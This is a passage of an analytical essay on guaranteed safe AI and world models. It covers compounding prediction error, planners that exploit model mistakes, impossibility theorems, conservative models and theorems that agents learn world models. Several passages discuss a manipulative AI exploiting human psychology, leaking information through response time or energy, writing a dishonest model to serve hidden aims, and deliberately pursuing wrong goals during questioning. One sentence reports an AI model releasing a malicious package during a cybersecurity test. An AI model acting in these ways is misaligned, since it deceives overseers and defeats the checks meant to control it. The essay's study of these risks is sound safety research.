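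He also pointed out that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. Biologists recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into small structures, and they have little idea what it does there. A modeller can allow for an imprecise measurement by widening a range of values, but it is much harder to allow for a process that nobody has discovered.

Moving a problem from the system to the model can make it easier, though. The ACAS X proof replaced the question of whether two aircraft will collide with narrower ones, such as whether pilots start to comply with an advisory within five seconds. Researchers can answer that by observing pilots. Threat modelling also relies on beliefs about how the world works, and writing those beliefs down as an explicit model lets other people find mistakes in them. Relying on a model is worthwhile when the model is easier to check than the system,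 but a model of the human body or of a society may be harder to check.

### How small errors grow

Developers can check a model most easily by comparing each prediction it makes for the next moment with what happens. A model can pass that check and still be badly wrong about the more distant future.

The formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)ⁿ, already shows how a small chance of error at each step weakens a proof over many steps. A different bound applies to models that predict quantities, such as the position of a vehicle. Let *e*ₙ be the distance between the predicted and actual positions after *n* steps. Two things contribute to the error at the next step. The model adds a new error of at most δ, and the real system may stretch the existing error by a factor of up to *L*, because objects that start slightly apart can move further apart. So

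*e*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *L* *e*ₙ + δ.

If the measurement of the starting position is wrong by *e*₀, applying this rule *n* times gives

*e*ₙ ≤ *L*ⁿ *e*₀ + δ(*L*ⁿ − 1)/(*L* − 1).

When *L* is 1, the bound is *e*₀ + *n*δ. The table shows the largest possible error for a model that starts from a perfect measurement and adds at most one centimetre of error at each step.

| How the real system treats an existing error | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
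|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10 percent a step (*L* = 0.9) | 10 centimetres | 10 centimetres |
| Leaves it unchanged (*L* = 1) | 50 centimetres | 1 metre |
| Stretches it by 10 percent a step (*L* = 1.1) | 11.6 metres | 1.4 kilometres |

Many machines behave like the first row, which is one reason engineers can trust them without having perfect models. In a system like the last row, a model ten times as accurate would reach the same error only about 24 steps later. The formula also supports Dickson's point about measurement. With *L* at 1.1, a one-centimetre error in the starting position could grow to 1.2 metres after 50 steps, even with a perfect model.

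These are worst cases. Errors often cancel out, and a system that keeps observing its surroundings can correct its predictions before they go far wrong. Observation helps least when an action can't be undone and its consequences appear late, as with the release of a virus.

### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

Both bounds require the model to be accurate for every situation and action. Developers usually measure accuracy in situations like those in their data, but an AI system may use the model to choose what to do next. Its planner, which compares possible actions, searches for the plan the model rates most highly. Some plans get high ratings only because the model is wrong about them.

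Suppose a model correctly recognises 999 of every 1,000 dangerous plans, and its mistakes are independent. If the planner considers 1,000 dangerous plans, there is a 63 percent chance that the model passes at least one as safe. With 10,000 it is nearly certain, and on average ten get through. A dangerous plan that gets through may also be faster or use fewer resources than any safe plan, in which case the planner will choose it. This can happen without any harmful intention, and it is more likely with a more powerful planner because it searches more plans.

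*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models, describes how errors accumulate and how planners favor plans that the model rates too optimistically. In one example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. If the model loses track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path. The planner then selects that path, and the robot may have too little time to stop when the obstacle comes back into view.

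The way developers train a model can make such gaps more likely. A model that learns to predict only what matters for a task, such as the score in a game, may treat two situations as identical because they lead to the same score, even though an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. Developers also often train agents on experience that a learned model has generated. Wang and colleagues note that such agents can retain the model's biases, so its mistakes can persist after an agent stops using the model.

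A verifier doesn't catch these mistakes if it relies on the same model. Checking each plan against a second model would help if the two models made independent mistakes. If each passed one dangerous plan in 1,000, only one in a million would get past both. But models trained on the same data are likely to miss the same dangers, and then the second check adds much less. Defenders of world models therefore rely more on conservative models, which by definition never leave out a harm that can happen.

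### Worden's argument about people and neural networks

*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) supports using world models to control AI systems but sets two conditions that are hard to meet together. The model must cover people and society as well as physics, and engineers must build it with conventional software instead of a neural network.

The reason for the first condition is that much of the harm an AI system might do depends on how people react. Physicists know fairly precisely where their theories apply. Newton's laws, for example, work at speeds well below that of light. Theories in history, psychology and economics have vaguer limits and seldom predict what people will do. Worden gives the example of a model that has to block a chatbot's harmful replies. It would need to predict what the user will think of each reply, but people often misjudge one another's thoughts, and the model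 may have very little information about the user.

Worden allows that a model could give broad probabilities for what people will do rather than exact predictions. The system would then have to block more actions, since more of them would carry some risk of harm. He still calls building such a model a daunting research challenge.

The second condition comes from Worden's account of how engineers learn to trust a device. They form a theory of how it works, test the theory, and use it to predict what will happen in cases they haven't tested. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it almost never leaves its rails, so engineers making its safety case needn't consider what it would do on a beach. Worden argues that nobody can have a useful theory of a large neural network, because a full account of it would be a list of billions of connection strengths, and the only way to get a prediction from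 the list is to run the network. He concludes that passing a test shows only that the network passed that test. In his view, even a superintelligent AI couldn't do better.

Worden illustrates this with a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but he says it might fail on any other pair of numbers, so nobody should trust it. He adds in a footnote that Bayesian reasoning doesn't help, because the probability before testing that the table is correct is unknown and might be so small that no finite number of successes would raise it close to 1.

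The example proves less than Worden claims. If the 120 tests are a random sample of the multiplications that people will ask for, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 percent confidence that the program gets at most 2.5 percent of them wrong, wherever the table came from. The footnote's claim is also too strong. Suppose the prior probability that the table is entirely correct is only one in 10¹⁰⁰, and that if it isn't, at least 1 percent of its answers are wrong. About 23,400 successes on random tests would still raise the probability that it is entirely correct to 99 percent, because each success multiplies the odds that it is.

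Worden's argument is stronger for rare errors. A table of the products of all pairs of four-digit numbers has 81 million entries. If one of them is wrong, 120 random tests have about one chance in 675,000 of finding it. A correct theory of how the program multiplies would establish whether all 81 million answers are right. Littlewood and Strigini found the same limit on testing for ordinary software, and it applies whether the program is a table or a network.

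Researchers can also prove some things about a neural network without running it on every input. Given a range of possible values for each input, a program can work through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that must contain each unit's output. In large networks the ranges tend to become too wide to be useful, and Hatfield-Dodds considers even models with a few billion parameters far too big for verification tools. Worden's conclusion therefore fairly describes what engineers can prove about today's large networks. It doesn't prove impossibility, because a system with a very long description can still have simple properties, as his locomotive does.

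If both of his conditions are necessary, engineers will have to write conventional software to model the subjects that have been hardest to describe with precise theories. Worden offers a partial way around this, in which neural networks would propose proofs and probabilistic inferences and conventional software would check them. The checks would catch faulty reasoning, but not errors in the model of society that the reasoning starts from. Someone would still have to answer Hatfield-Dodds's question about whether the model matches reality.

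### What the impossibility theorems show

Several researchers have tried to prove that verification has limits that engineering could not remove, but some of their conclusions are broader than their theorems support.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures the information in a string of symbols *x* by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x*), which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints *x*. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the digits themselves. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy as one string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for the statement that the output complies with the policy.

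The theorem applies to any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For every sufficiently large number *n*, such a system can't prove "*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*" for any string *x*. If it could, a program could go through the proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print its *x*. The program would need to contain only the system's rules and the number *n*, so its length would be a constant plus an amount that grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*. For large *n*, that total is less than *n*. A program shorter than *n* would therefore print *x*, although the system had proved that no such program exists.

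Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a given level of complexity. This doesn't follow, because the contradiction comes entirely from proving that *K*(*x*) is greater than *n*, and a verifier needs to prove only *P*(*x*). Suppose the policy requires the output to be an exact copy of the input, and the input is a million random digits. A computer can confirm compliance by comparing the digits one at a time, even though the theorem prevents it from proving that they are complex.

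Hasan recommends that each action carry its own proof of compliance. This is sensible advice, but the theorem doesn't support it, because if a verifier couldn't certify some compliant action, that action would have no proof the verifier could accept. The theorem also doesn't show whether a world model is accurate.

An older argument, made in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* by Alfonseca and colleagues, has a similar weakness. It holds that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, answers in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that people can design programs to be predictable. Developers need a proof only about the program they are building, and they can get one even if no method works for every possible program.

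Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified forms of what the paper calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete. No known method quickly solves every large case of an NP-complete problem, though software solves many practical cases. Young also argues that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as harm must be incomplete. A better world model wouldn't fix that, because the gap would be in the safety specification.

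In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) consider a simulated environment in which people test an AI agent before releasing it. They ask how small the simulation can be if it must reproduce exactly what the agent would observe, whatever the agent does. The designer can leave out anything that never affects what the agent observes. For example, a simulation for testing a simple robot doesn't need quantum physics or parts of the planet that the robot can't reach. This counts against the idea that a useful model must simulate everything in full physical detail.

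The central construction groups an agent's possible histories together if they lead to the same probabilities for what the agent will observe, whatever sequence of actions it takes next. For example, if a door opens on the third press of a button and nothing else affects it, the model has to remember only the number of presses. Rosas and colleagues prove that these groups form the smallest model that uses only information from the past, and that every other such model reduces to it.

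Other models can be smaller still, but the method that most reliably shrinks them uses "quasi-probabilities", some of which may be negative. Such a model still gives the correct probabilities for what the agent observes, but people can't use it to generate a sequence of events inside the simulated world or easily interpret its internal states. Investigators may also want to run a model backwards from a bad outcome to its causes, but they can do this exactly only in some environments. The fundamental limit that the paper describes is this trade-off, which means that no single model is best for every purpose.

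The trade-off doesn't rule out accurate models, and the theorems give no estimate of how large the smallest model of a city or an economy would be. The theorems start from a complete and correct account of how observations depend on actions, which Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt anyone can obtain.

A simulation that is perfect from the agent's point of view may also leave out the harm that people care about. Suppose a robot damages a gas pipe but has no sensor that could detect the leak or any of its effects. The simulation can omit the leak without changing anything the robot observes, although a real leak could kill people nearby. The designer can require the model to predict the leak too, but then the model has to cover the building and the people in it as well as the robot's sensors. Rosas and colleagues also require exact predictions and leave approximate models to future work, so their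 results don't show how much more a designer could omit by accepting a rougher model.

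## The reply that a world model can be rough if it is conservative

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that a safety guarantee seldom needs a precise model (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The temperature could be 20 degrees or 45 under this model, but if the prediction is true, anyone who needs it to stay below 50 can rely on the model. On this view, Dickson would need to simulate a whole human body only if he wanted to know exactly what a virus would do to it.

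In logicians' terms, a model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. Ammann argues that safety requires soundness, which people can often have without completeness. They also don't need to measure the starting conditions exactly, since a model can start from, say, a range of possible temperatures instead of a single one.

A world model that allows any outcome is sound, because it is never wrong, but no plan can be proved safe under it. A system that needed such a proof before acting could do nothing. Ammann's reply therefore works only where people can make the range of allowed outcomes wide enough to include whatever happens and narrow enough that the system can prove some useful plans safe.

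### Probability and nondeterminism

A model can express uncertainty in two ways. Suppose a heated tank gains 1, 2 or 3 degrees each minute. A probabilistic model might give each gain a one in three chance, regardless of what happened in earlier minutes. An engineer plans to heat the tank for ten minutes without checking it, starting from 20.5 degrees. It will pass 50 degrees only if it gains 3 degrees every minute, which has a one in 59,049 chance under the model. The engineer may well accept that risk. But if the tank holds a fluid that always gains 3 degrees a minute, the plan will take it past 50 degrees every time.

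A nondeterministic model lists the same three possibilities without giving them probabilities. The verifier has to check every sequence the model allows, including ten 3-degree gains in a row, so it rejects the plan. "Nondeterministic" here means that the model leaves a question open and the guarantee has to hold whatever the answer is, which Dalrymple and colleagues stress is different from "random".

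The two kinds of uncertainty can also appear in one model. An engineer may know only that a pump's chance of failing in a given hour is between one in a million and one in a thousand. The verifier then uses whichever value in that range is worst for safety. Ammann recommends models of this sort, which use what mathematicians call imprecise probability. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on a language for writing them, under a programme that later changed its focus.

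### What a safety margin costs

Suppose the tank must stay below 50 degrees, and a controller measures it once a minute and decides whether to heat it for the next minute. According to the model, heating adds between 1 and 3 degrees a minute, and the tank never warms up while the heater is off. The controller therefore heats only when the temperature is below 47. The proof is that even the fastest rise in the model, starting from below 47, ends below 50.

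Someone then fills the tank with a new fluid that gains 4 degrees a minute. If the tank is cold, a runtime monitor will detect after one minute that the rise was outside the predicted range, and it can switch off the heater well before the tank gets too hot. If the tank is already at 46.9 degrees, the controller heats it for another minute and the next measurement is 50.9, so the monitor detects the error too late. A monitor can make up for a wrong model only if the error becomes detectable before it causes harm.

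A more conservative model might allow for rises of up to 5 degrees a minute. The controller would then stop heating at 45 degrees, and the new fluid would get no hotter than 49. But the tank would also be cooler, so the controller would be safe but of no use to a factory that needs to keep the fluid at 46 degrees or more.

The general rule is that heating must stop at

50 − *rt*,

where *r* is the fastest rise the model allows, in degrees a minute, and *t* is the number of minutes between measurements. The rule suggests a way out of the dilemma. If the cautious controller measures the tank every 30 seconds, it can keep heating up to 47.5 degrees, which is warmer than the original controller allowed. Better sensors can thus recover some of the usefulness that a wide model gives up.

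A second drawback of a wide range is that the monitor raises fewer alarms. Under the cautious model, a faulty heater could start adding 4 degrees a minute instead of 3 without triggering an alarm. An engineer can deal with this by using the wide range to decide when to stop heating and the narrow one to decide when to call a technician.

It is less obvious where the figure of 5 degrees should come from. Records of the old fluid would support 3. Physics is a better basis, because how fast a fluid warms depends on the heater's power and how much heat the fluid absorbs for each degree. Cooking oil absorbs about half as much as the same weight of water. If water rises by up to 3 degrees a minute in this tank, oil could rise by 6, and even the cautious model would be wrong. An engineer who knew the heater's power and which fluids the factory stocks could work this out in advance. A conservative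 model needs much less detail than a precise one, but someone still has to know the extremes it must cover.

Some mistakes in a model can't be fixed by choosing a more conservative number. If the new fluid reacts chemically and gives off heat, it will keep warming after the heater is off, which the model rules out at any heating rate. The modeller has to think of that possibility before allowing for it. Hatfield-Dodds raised the same difficulty about undiscovered biological processes.

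The range also widens as the model predicts further ahead. After ten minutes of heating without a measurement, the tank may have gained anything from 10 to 30 degrees. The range widens much faster in systems that magnify small differences. In a conservative model, the earlier bound on prediction error, which reached 1.4 kilometres after 100 steps, becomes the width of the range.

Ammann accepts this limit. She says the approach suits well-understood settings where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Where the range of predicted outcomes widens quickly, she suggests verifying a system for a short period at a time, with a shutdown or a fallback controller ready in case the next verification fails.

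### A conservative model of a virus

Ammann applies the same reasoning to Dickson's hardest case. She agrees that scientists would need an impossible amount of measurement and computation to predict how often a patient will cough. But she argues that to guarantee a virus can't infect people, they would only need to check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each check would involve a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, for example, there would be 90,000 pairs to check, which is a large job but vastly smaller than simulating a body.

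The test would reject some harmless and useful things, including certain gene therapies that work by entering cells. Ammann proposes a second step that would allow some of these. Laboratories would try to develop an antibody against each suspicious protein, and synthesisers would refuse only the sequences for which none could be found. She says this is beyond current capabilities.

The first step may not be conservative. Influenza viruses enter cells by attaching to sugars on the cell surface, some of which are bound to fats instead of proteins. A check limited to pairs of proteins could miss a virus that entered this way. Biologists know about these sugars and could add them to the model, but the example shows how easily a model that looks cautious can leave out a route to harm. A sequence may also be dangerous without helping a virus enter a cell, for instance if it encodes a toxin.

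Dickson was criticising a proposal by Steve Omohundro and Tegmark. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro wrote that they had in mind a simpler plan, in which a biosafety board would decide which sequences belong on an approved list. He said they had never meant software to judge which sequences are safe.

### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that was both highly accurate and easy to understand. They note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose a nondeterministic model instead, which lists a set of things each person might do, and the verifier checks that the system is safe for every combination of those actions. The later ACAS X proof treated the second pilot this way, allowing any manoeuvre within a limit on acceleration.

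A rough but conservative model works well when physics limits what people can do, but it can also be very restrictive. Suppose a driverless car has to be stationary before anyone could step in front of it. A pedestrian 1.5 metres from its path, running at 3 metres a second, could be in the way within half a second. Even if the car brakes with no delay at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop in that time only from about 8 miles per hour or less, so it would have to crawl past everyone standing at the kerb. If the model assumed that pedestrians look before they step out, the car could drive at a normal speed, but the model would no longer include everything pedestrians do.

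Crowds can be easier to model than individuals. Ammann thinks the approach suits problems in which individual choices average out. If each of a million households has a 1 percent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, and they decide independently, the number that do will almost always be within 500 of 10,000, which a grid operator can plan for. But if they are all watching the same football match, their decisions aren't independent, and a conservative model would need a much wider range at half-time.

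Physics hardly restricts what people may come to believe or do after reading a message. One reader of Ammann's essay asked how anyone could produce a conservative model of human psychology. If the model includes every reaction some person might have, almost any message could end in harm, so the verifier has to block nearly all of them. If the model leaves out the unlikely reactions, a manipulative AI could look for those. Ammann agrees that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. But she also says the approach is meant for AI systems capable enough to exploit human psychology, which is why the reader thought the question mattered.

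Her answer is to limit how much such a system can communicate. Suppose the verifier accepts a solution only with proof that it is correct and that no other solution exists. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit of information, a single yes or no. Another reader pointed out that this suggests a crude model of psychology, in which people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits. The reader added that nobody knows that number, and that a system could leak more information through the time or energy it takes to answer.

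Even under this limit, a thousand uses would convey up to 1,000 bits, enough to encode only about 125 characters of text. If a task has 1,000 acceptable solutions, the AI's choice among them conveys another ten bits each time, so Ammann would allow some choice but cap it. A conversation can't work under such a rule. The reader who had asked about psychology also wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work would still be possible, a fair request of any proposal that achieves safety by narrowing what a system may do.

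In a blunter reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that people can build conservative models that are narrow enough to be useful. He complained that advocates describe well-understood, closed settings when they argue that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. That criticism has force, because the settings Ammann recommends overlap only partly with the dangers she describes. She anticipated this objection, arguing that securing power grids, water supplies and software would make it harder for a rogue AI or a human attacker to do great damage, even if the AI itself came with no guarantee.

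Hatfield-Dodds also wrote that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because a guarantee based on a world model holds only if the model is right, and monitoring checks whether it is.

In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, he backed his wider scepticism by betting $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. He loses if someone designs such a lock and makes three copies by the end of 2026, and experts fail to pick it by the end of 2027. A lock is a small device with no chaotic behaviour, but a world model of it would have to include everything a skilled person might do to it with tools.

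### How often the model may be wrong

No one can be certain that a range includes every possibility. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues quantifies the remaining doubt, where ε is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee falls to about 37 percent over 10,000 steps, but if ε is one in a million, it stays at about 99 percent.

For a tank with one measurement a minute, 10,000 steps take about a week. Over a year, an error rate of one in a million supports a guarantee of only 59 percent. To reach 99 percent, the model could be wrong at most about once in 52 million minutes.

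These figures are lower limits, since a wrong prediction often does no harm. For example, a rise of 4 degrees doesn't matter if the tank is at 30. The formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at every step, however unusual the conditions. An error rate averaged over ordinary weeks wouldn't justify using the formula in the week when the factory changes its fluid.

Somebody also has to establish ε. If they do it from observation alone, the 3/*n* rule applies again, and it takes 3 million correct predictions in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that ε is at most one in a million. One tank would need nearly six years to supply them. A hundred tanks would need three weeks, but the result would cover only the fluids and heaters in those tanks. Making the range wider lowers ε, and if physics fixes the limits of the range, nobody has to rely only on counting correct predictions.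 This is the best argument for conservative models, and it is strongest for machines.

### Two general arguments for world models

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue, among other things, that this objection would count against every approach to safety, since any approach relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. They conclude that if nobody can write a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way.

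They are right that every approach assumes something, even a plain count of successful tests, but some approaches assume much less than others. To trust a DNA synthesiser that keeps to an approved list, we need beliefs about its circuits and the list, but not about how an unfamiliar virus would affect the body. People can also have good reason to trust something without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained its main effect, because they had seen it help earlier patients. They assumed that later patients would be similar, which is a belief about the world but far from a detailed model of it. The argument therefore shows that a safety guarantee needs assumptions, but not that a detailed world model is the best way to supply them.

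Dalrymple and colleagues' other answer is that if AI can become dangerous enough to escape human control, it must be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models. In many of the scenarios that worry people most, an AI escapes by making complicated plans and carrying them out reliably, which it could do only if it could predict the results of its actions.

This is a good reply to anyone who fears such plans and also thinks the world is too chaotic for useful prediction. It gives less reason to think people can get a model that supports a guarantee, because attackers and defenders need different things. An attacker needs only one plan that works, and can choose one that depends only on things it understands well. It can also adjust the plan as it goes, so it doesn't need to predict everything at the start. A plan with a 90 percent chance of success is reliable enough for an attacker,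 but a guarantee that fails one time in ten is of little use to a defender, who needs a model that is right about every plan the AI might try.

The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't use. If it exists only as billions of connection strengths in a neural network, it is at best a black-box simulator, near the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' own scale. People could ask the AI to write its knowledge out as a readable model, but they would be depending on the honesty of the system they were trying to guard against. So they would have to check the model by other means, and the argument includes no reason to think they could do that in time.

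An AI can also cause serious harm without an accurate model of the world. Claude Mythos 5 released its malicious package during Anthropic's cybersecurity test partly because it wrongly discounted evidence that the internet it had reached was real.

### Whether AI help will come in time

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI expect AI itself to do much of the modelling. Dickson's fourth objection was that this help would come too late. He accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but he thought the earlier steps of writing the model and the specification were harder. Experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, and an AI that matched a human expert would only add more hours of the same kind. He therefore expected major help to come only from superintelligent AI, if at all, and thought the dangers would already have arrived by then.

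Theorem proving has improved greatly since he wrote. Ammann cited a rise from 26 to 63 percent in one year on miniF2F, a set of mathematical problems for automated provers. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI could write programs with proofs of their correctness for 82 percent of tasks in the language Dafny, but only 27 percent in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) called AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but warned that a careless rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

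The effort of producing a proof is thus much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. This helps with the verifier, one of the three components of guaranteed safe AI, and with software, where a program's surroundings may be simple enough to describe completely. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any file smaller than one gigabyte.

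That theorem is a useful guarantee, but it doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too. This isn't a worry here, because the converted library also passed zlib's ordinary tests. In general, though, a proof covers only what its statement covers, and somebody has to check whether the statement matches what people wanted.

Mathematicians now face that problem on a large scale. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice the error at once. But of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code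 that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

Other statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The statement's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the most intricate definitions, and by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

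A successful proof doesn't give this sort of reassurance about a world model. A mathematician who garbles a theorem will often produce a false statement, which no correct prover can prove, so a successful proof is some evidence that the statement is right. But a modeller who leaves out a danger makes the safety theorem easier to prove. The tank's controller is provably safe under the model that allows only 3 degrees a minute, and proving it safe would be even easier under a model in which the heater did nothing. A powerful prover can find a flawless proof from a false description of the tank, and the proof won't reveal the mistake.

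AI may help with the description as well. Ammann imagines an assistant that suggests parts of a model, points out contradictions, and looks for surprising consequences that would help an expert see what is missing. She doesn't want AI to take over the modelling, since the model could then inherit the AI's mistakes or serve its hidden aims. Human experts would still have to be able to read and check all of the model. The Lean results from 2026 are weak evidence that such an assistant would succeed, because they concern mathematics and software. None of them required an accurate model of a chemical plant, a cell or a person. Dickson's objection still stands for modelling, the part he cared about most.

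One kind of modelling becomes easier when proofs take little effort to produce. An engineer can use the prover to find how wide a range could be before the guarantee failed, instead of choosing a range and hoping it is wide enough. For the controller that stops at 45 degrees, the limit is a heating rate of 5 degrees a minute. The engineer then has to establish only whether anything in the factory could heat the tank faster than that, which can largely be determined from the heater's power and a list of fluids. A developer could similarly find how persuasive a chatbot's replies could be before the guarantee failed, but would have no measurement comparable to the heater's power for checking whether the replies stayed within that limit.

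## The case that the model must be learned

Researchers who favour learned models argue that an AI system can't act safely in settings such as a chatbot conversation, a national economy or a busy street unless it can predict how they will respond. They also argue that nobody can write the rules for those predictions by hand, so the system has to learn them from data.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about hand-written rules by noting that AI systems already solve prediction problems in fields that people can't yet model. There is an older dispute about whether a capable system needs to predict at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep looking at its surroundings instead of representing them. Several theorems are meant to prove him wrong.

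### What capable agents must have learned

The oldest argument is the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, they proved only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed pattern of responses as a model, but the response could be the same in every state. For example, if a boiler's valve should always be open, a valve fixed open would count as a model of the boiler.

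*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a more informative result about agents that keep performing well when conditions change. The agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, which a known formula scores. Someone changes the environment, for instance by fixing one variable at a particular value, and the agent adapts its decision. If it decides as well as possible after every change of this kind, and after every random mixture of them, its decisions are enough to reconstruct which variables influence the score, which cause which, and with what probabilities.

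A forecaster's decisions can reveal the probability it assigns to an event. Suppose a forecaster wins a point for correctly saying whether a road will be icy, and an experimenter announces that heaters will keep the road clear on a random fraction *q* of mornings. If ice would otherwise form with probability *p*, it now forms with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, and the best forecast changes from "ice" to "no ice" when that falls below one half. A forecaster who changes at *q* = 1/3 must be acting as if *p* were 3/4. Decisions can also reveal whether a forecaster has learned what causes what. Storms follow a falling barometer, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm, so a forecaster who had learned only the correlation would wrongly predict one.

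An agent whose decisions fall slightly short of the best when its environment changes still reveals an approximate causal model, though the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly the best decision after such changes.

The theorem has exceptions only in finely tuned environments, but it doesn't cover decisions that affect the part of the world that determines the score. It covers a weather forecaster's decisions but not a driver's, because braking changes what the car behind does. The theorem also considers only changes to variables already in the environment, so its converse doesn't guarantee good decisions when something entirely new appears.

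Richens and colleagues dealt with agents whose actions do change the world. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps, such as fetching a tool and then repairing a machine, and it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

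√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

In this method, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, one goal might be for a door to open more than 30 times in 100 attempts, and the other for it to open 30 times or fewer. The experimenter then varies the threshold and notes where the agent's choice changes, which shows roughly how often the door opens.

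In this sense, a capable agent must learn a world model, whatever its design or training. The result adds some precision to Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that an AI able to carry out long, dangerous plans would show that an accurate enough model can exist. The exception is an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action, which Richens and colleagues proved can behave perfectly while revealing nothing about the probabilities.

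### Why that model can't yet support a guarantee

These theorems are about competence, and a system can be safe without being competent. A driverless car that never leaves its garage, for example, is safe without a model of the street. The theorems therefore support the claim that a system useful across many long tasks must have learned how its surroundings work, which is narrower than the claim people cite them for.

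Suppose an agent handles goals of up to 101 steps and succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent. It may still have learned very little about rare dangers. The table shows the formula's results for three probabilities.

| True probability of an event | Largest possible error in the estimate | Error as a multiple of the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
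| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0047 | 4.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 149 |

The estimate is good for common events, but it could put the one-in-a-million event at zero or at about one in 6,700. Under the formula, reducing the largest error to a tenth of that event's true probability would require an agent that could handle goals of about 220 million steps. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent needn't learn low-probability transitions. Those transitions matter most if the rare event is a fatal accident.

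Their experimental results are also mixed. They trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five possible actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, yet the method still recovered models with a low average error. This is encouraging for understanding agents, but a low average error doesn't rule out a large error in a dangerous state.

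The theorem also assumes fixed probabilities, which is a further obstacle because they often change under distribution shift. Richens and colleagues note that performing well on new goals in one environment takes strictly less causal knowledge than performing well in new environments. An agent could therefore excel at every task on today's streets without having learned what it would need if the traffic changed. The theorem is also limited to environments that the agent can see in full, and parts of a real street are hidden from view.

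Anyone relying on the extracted model would also have to know that the agent is as competent as the formula assumes. Tests could show this only for conditions like those tested. An agent that deliberately pursued the wrong goals during questioning could also produce a false model. Richens and colleagues still see the method as a promising route to safety, because the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. They call for versions that work at larger scale.

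### Scientist AI and its bound on harm

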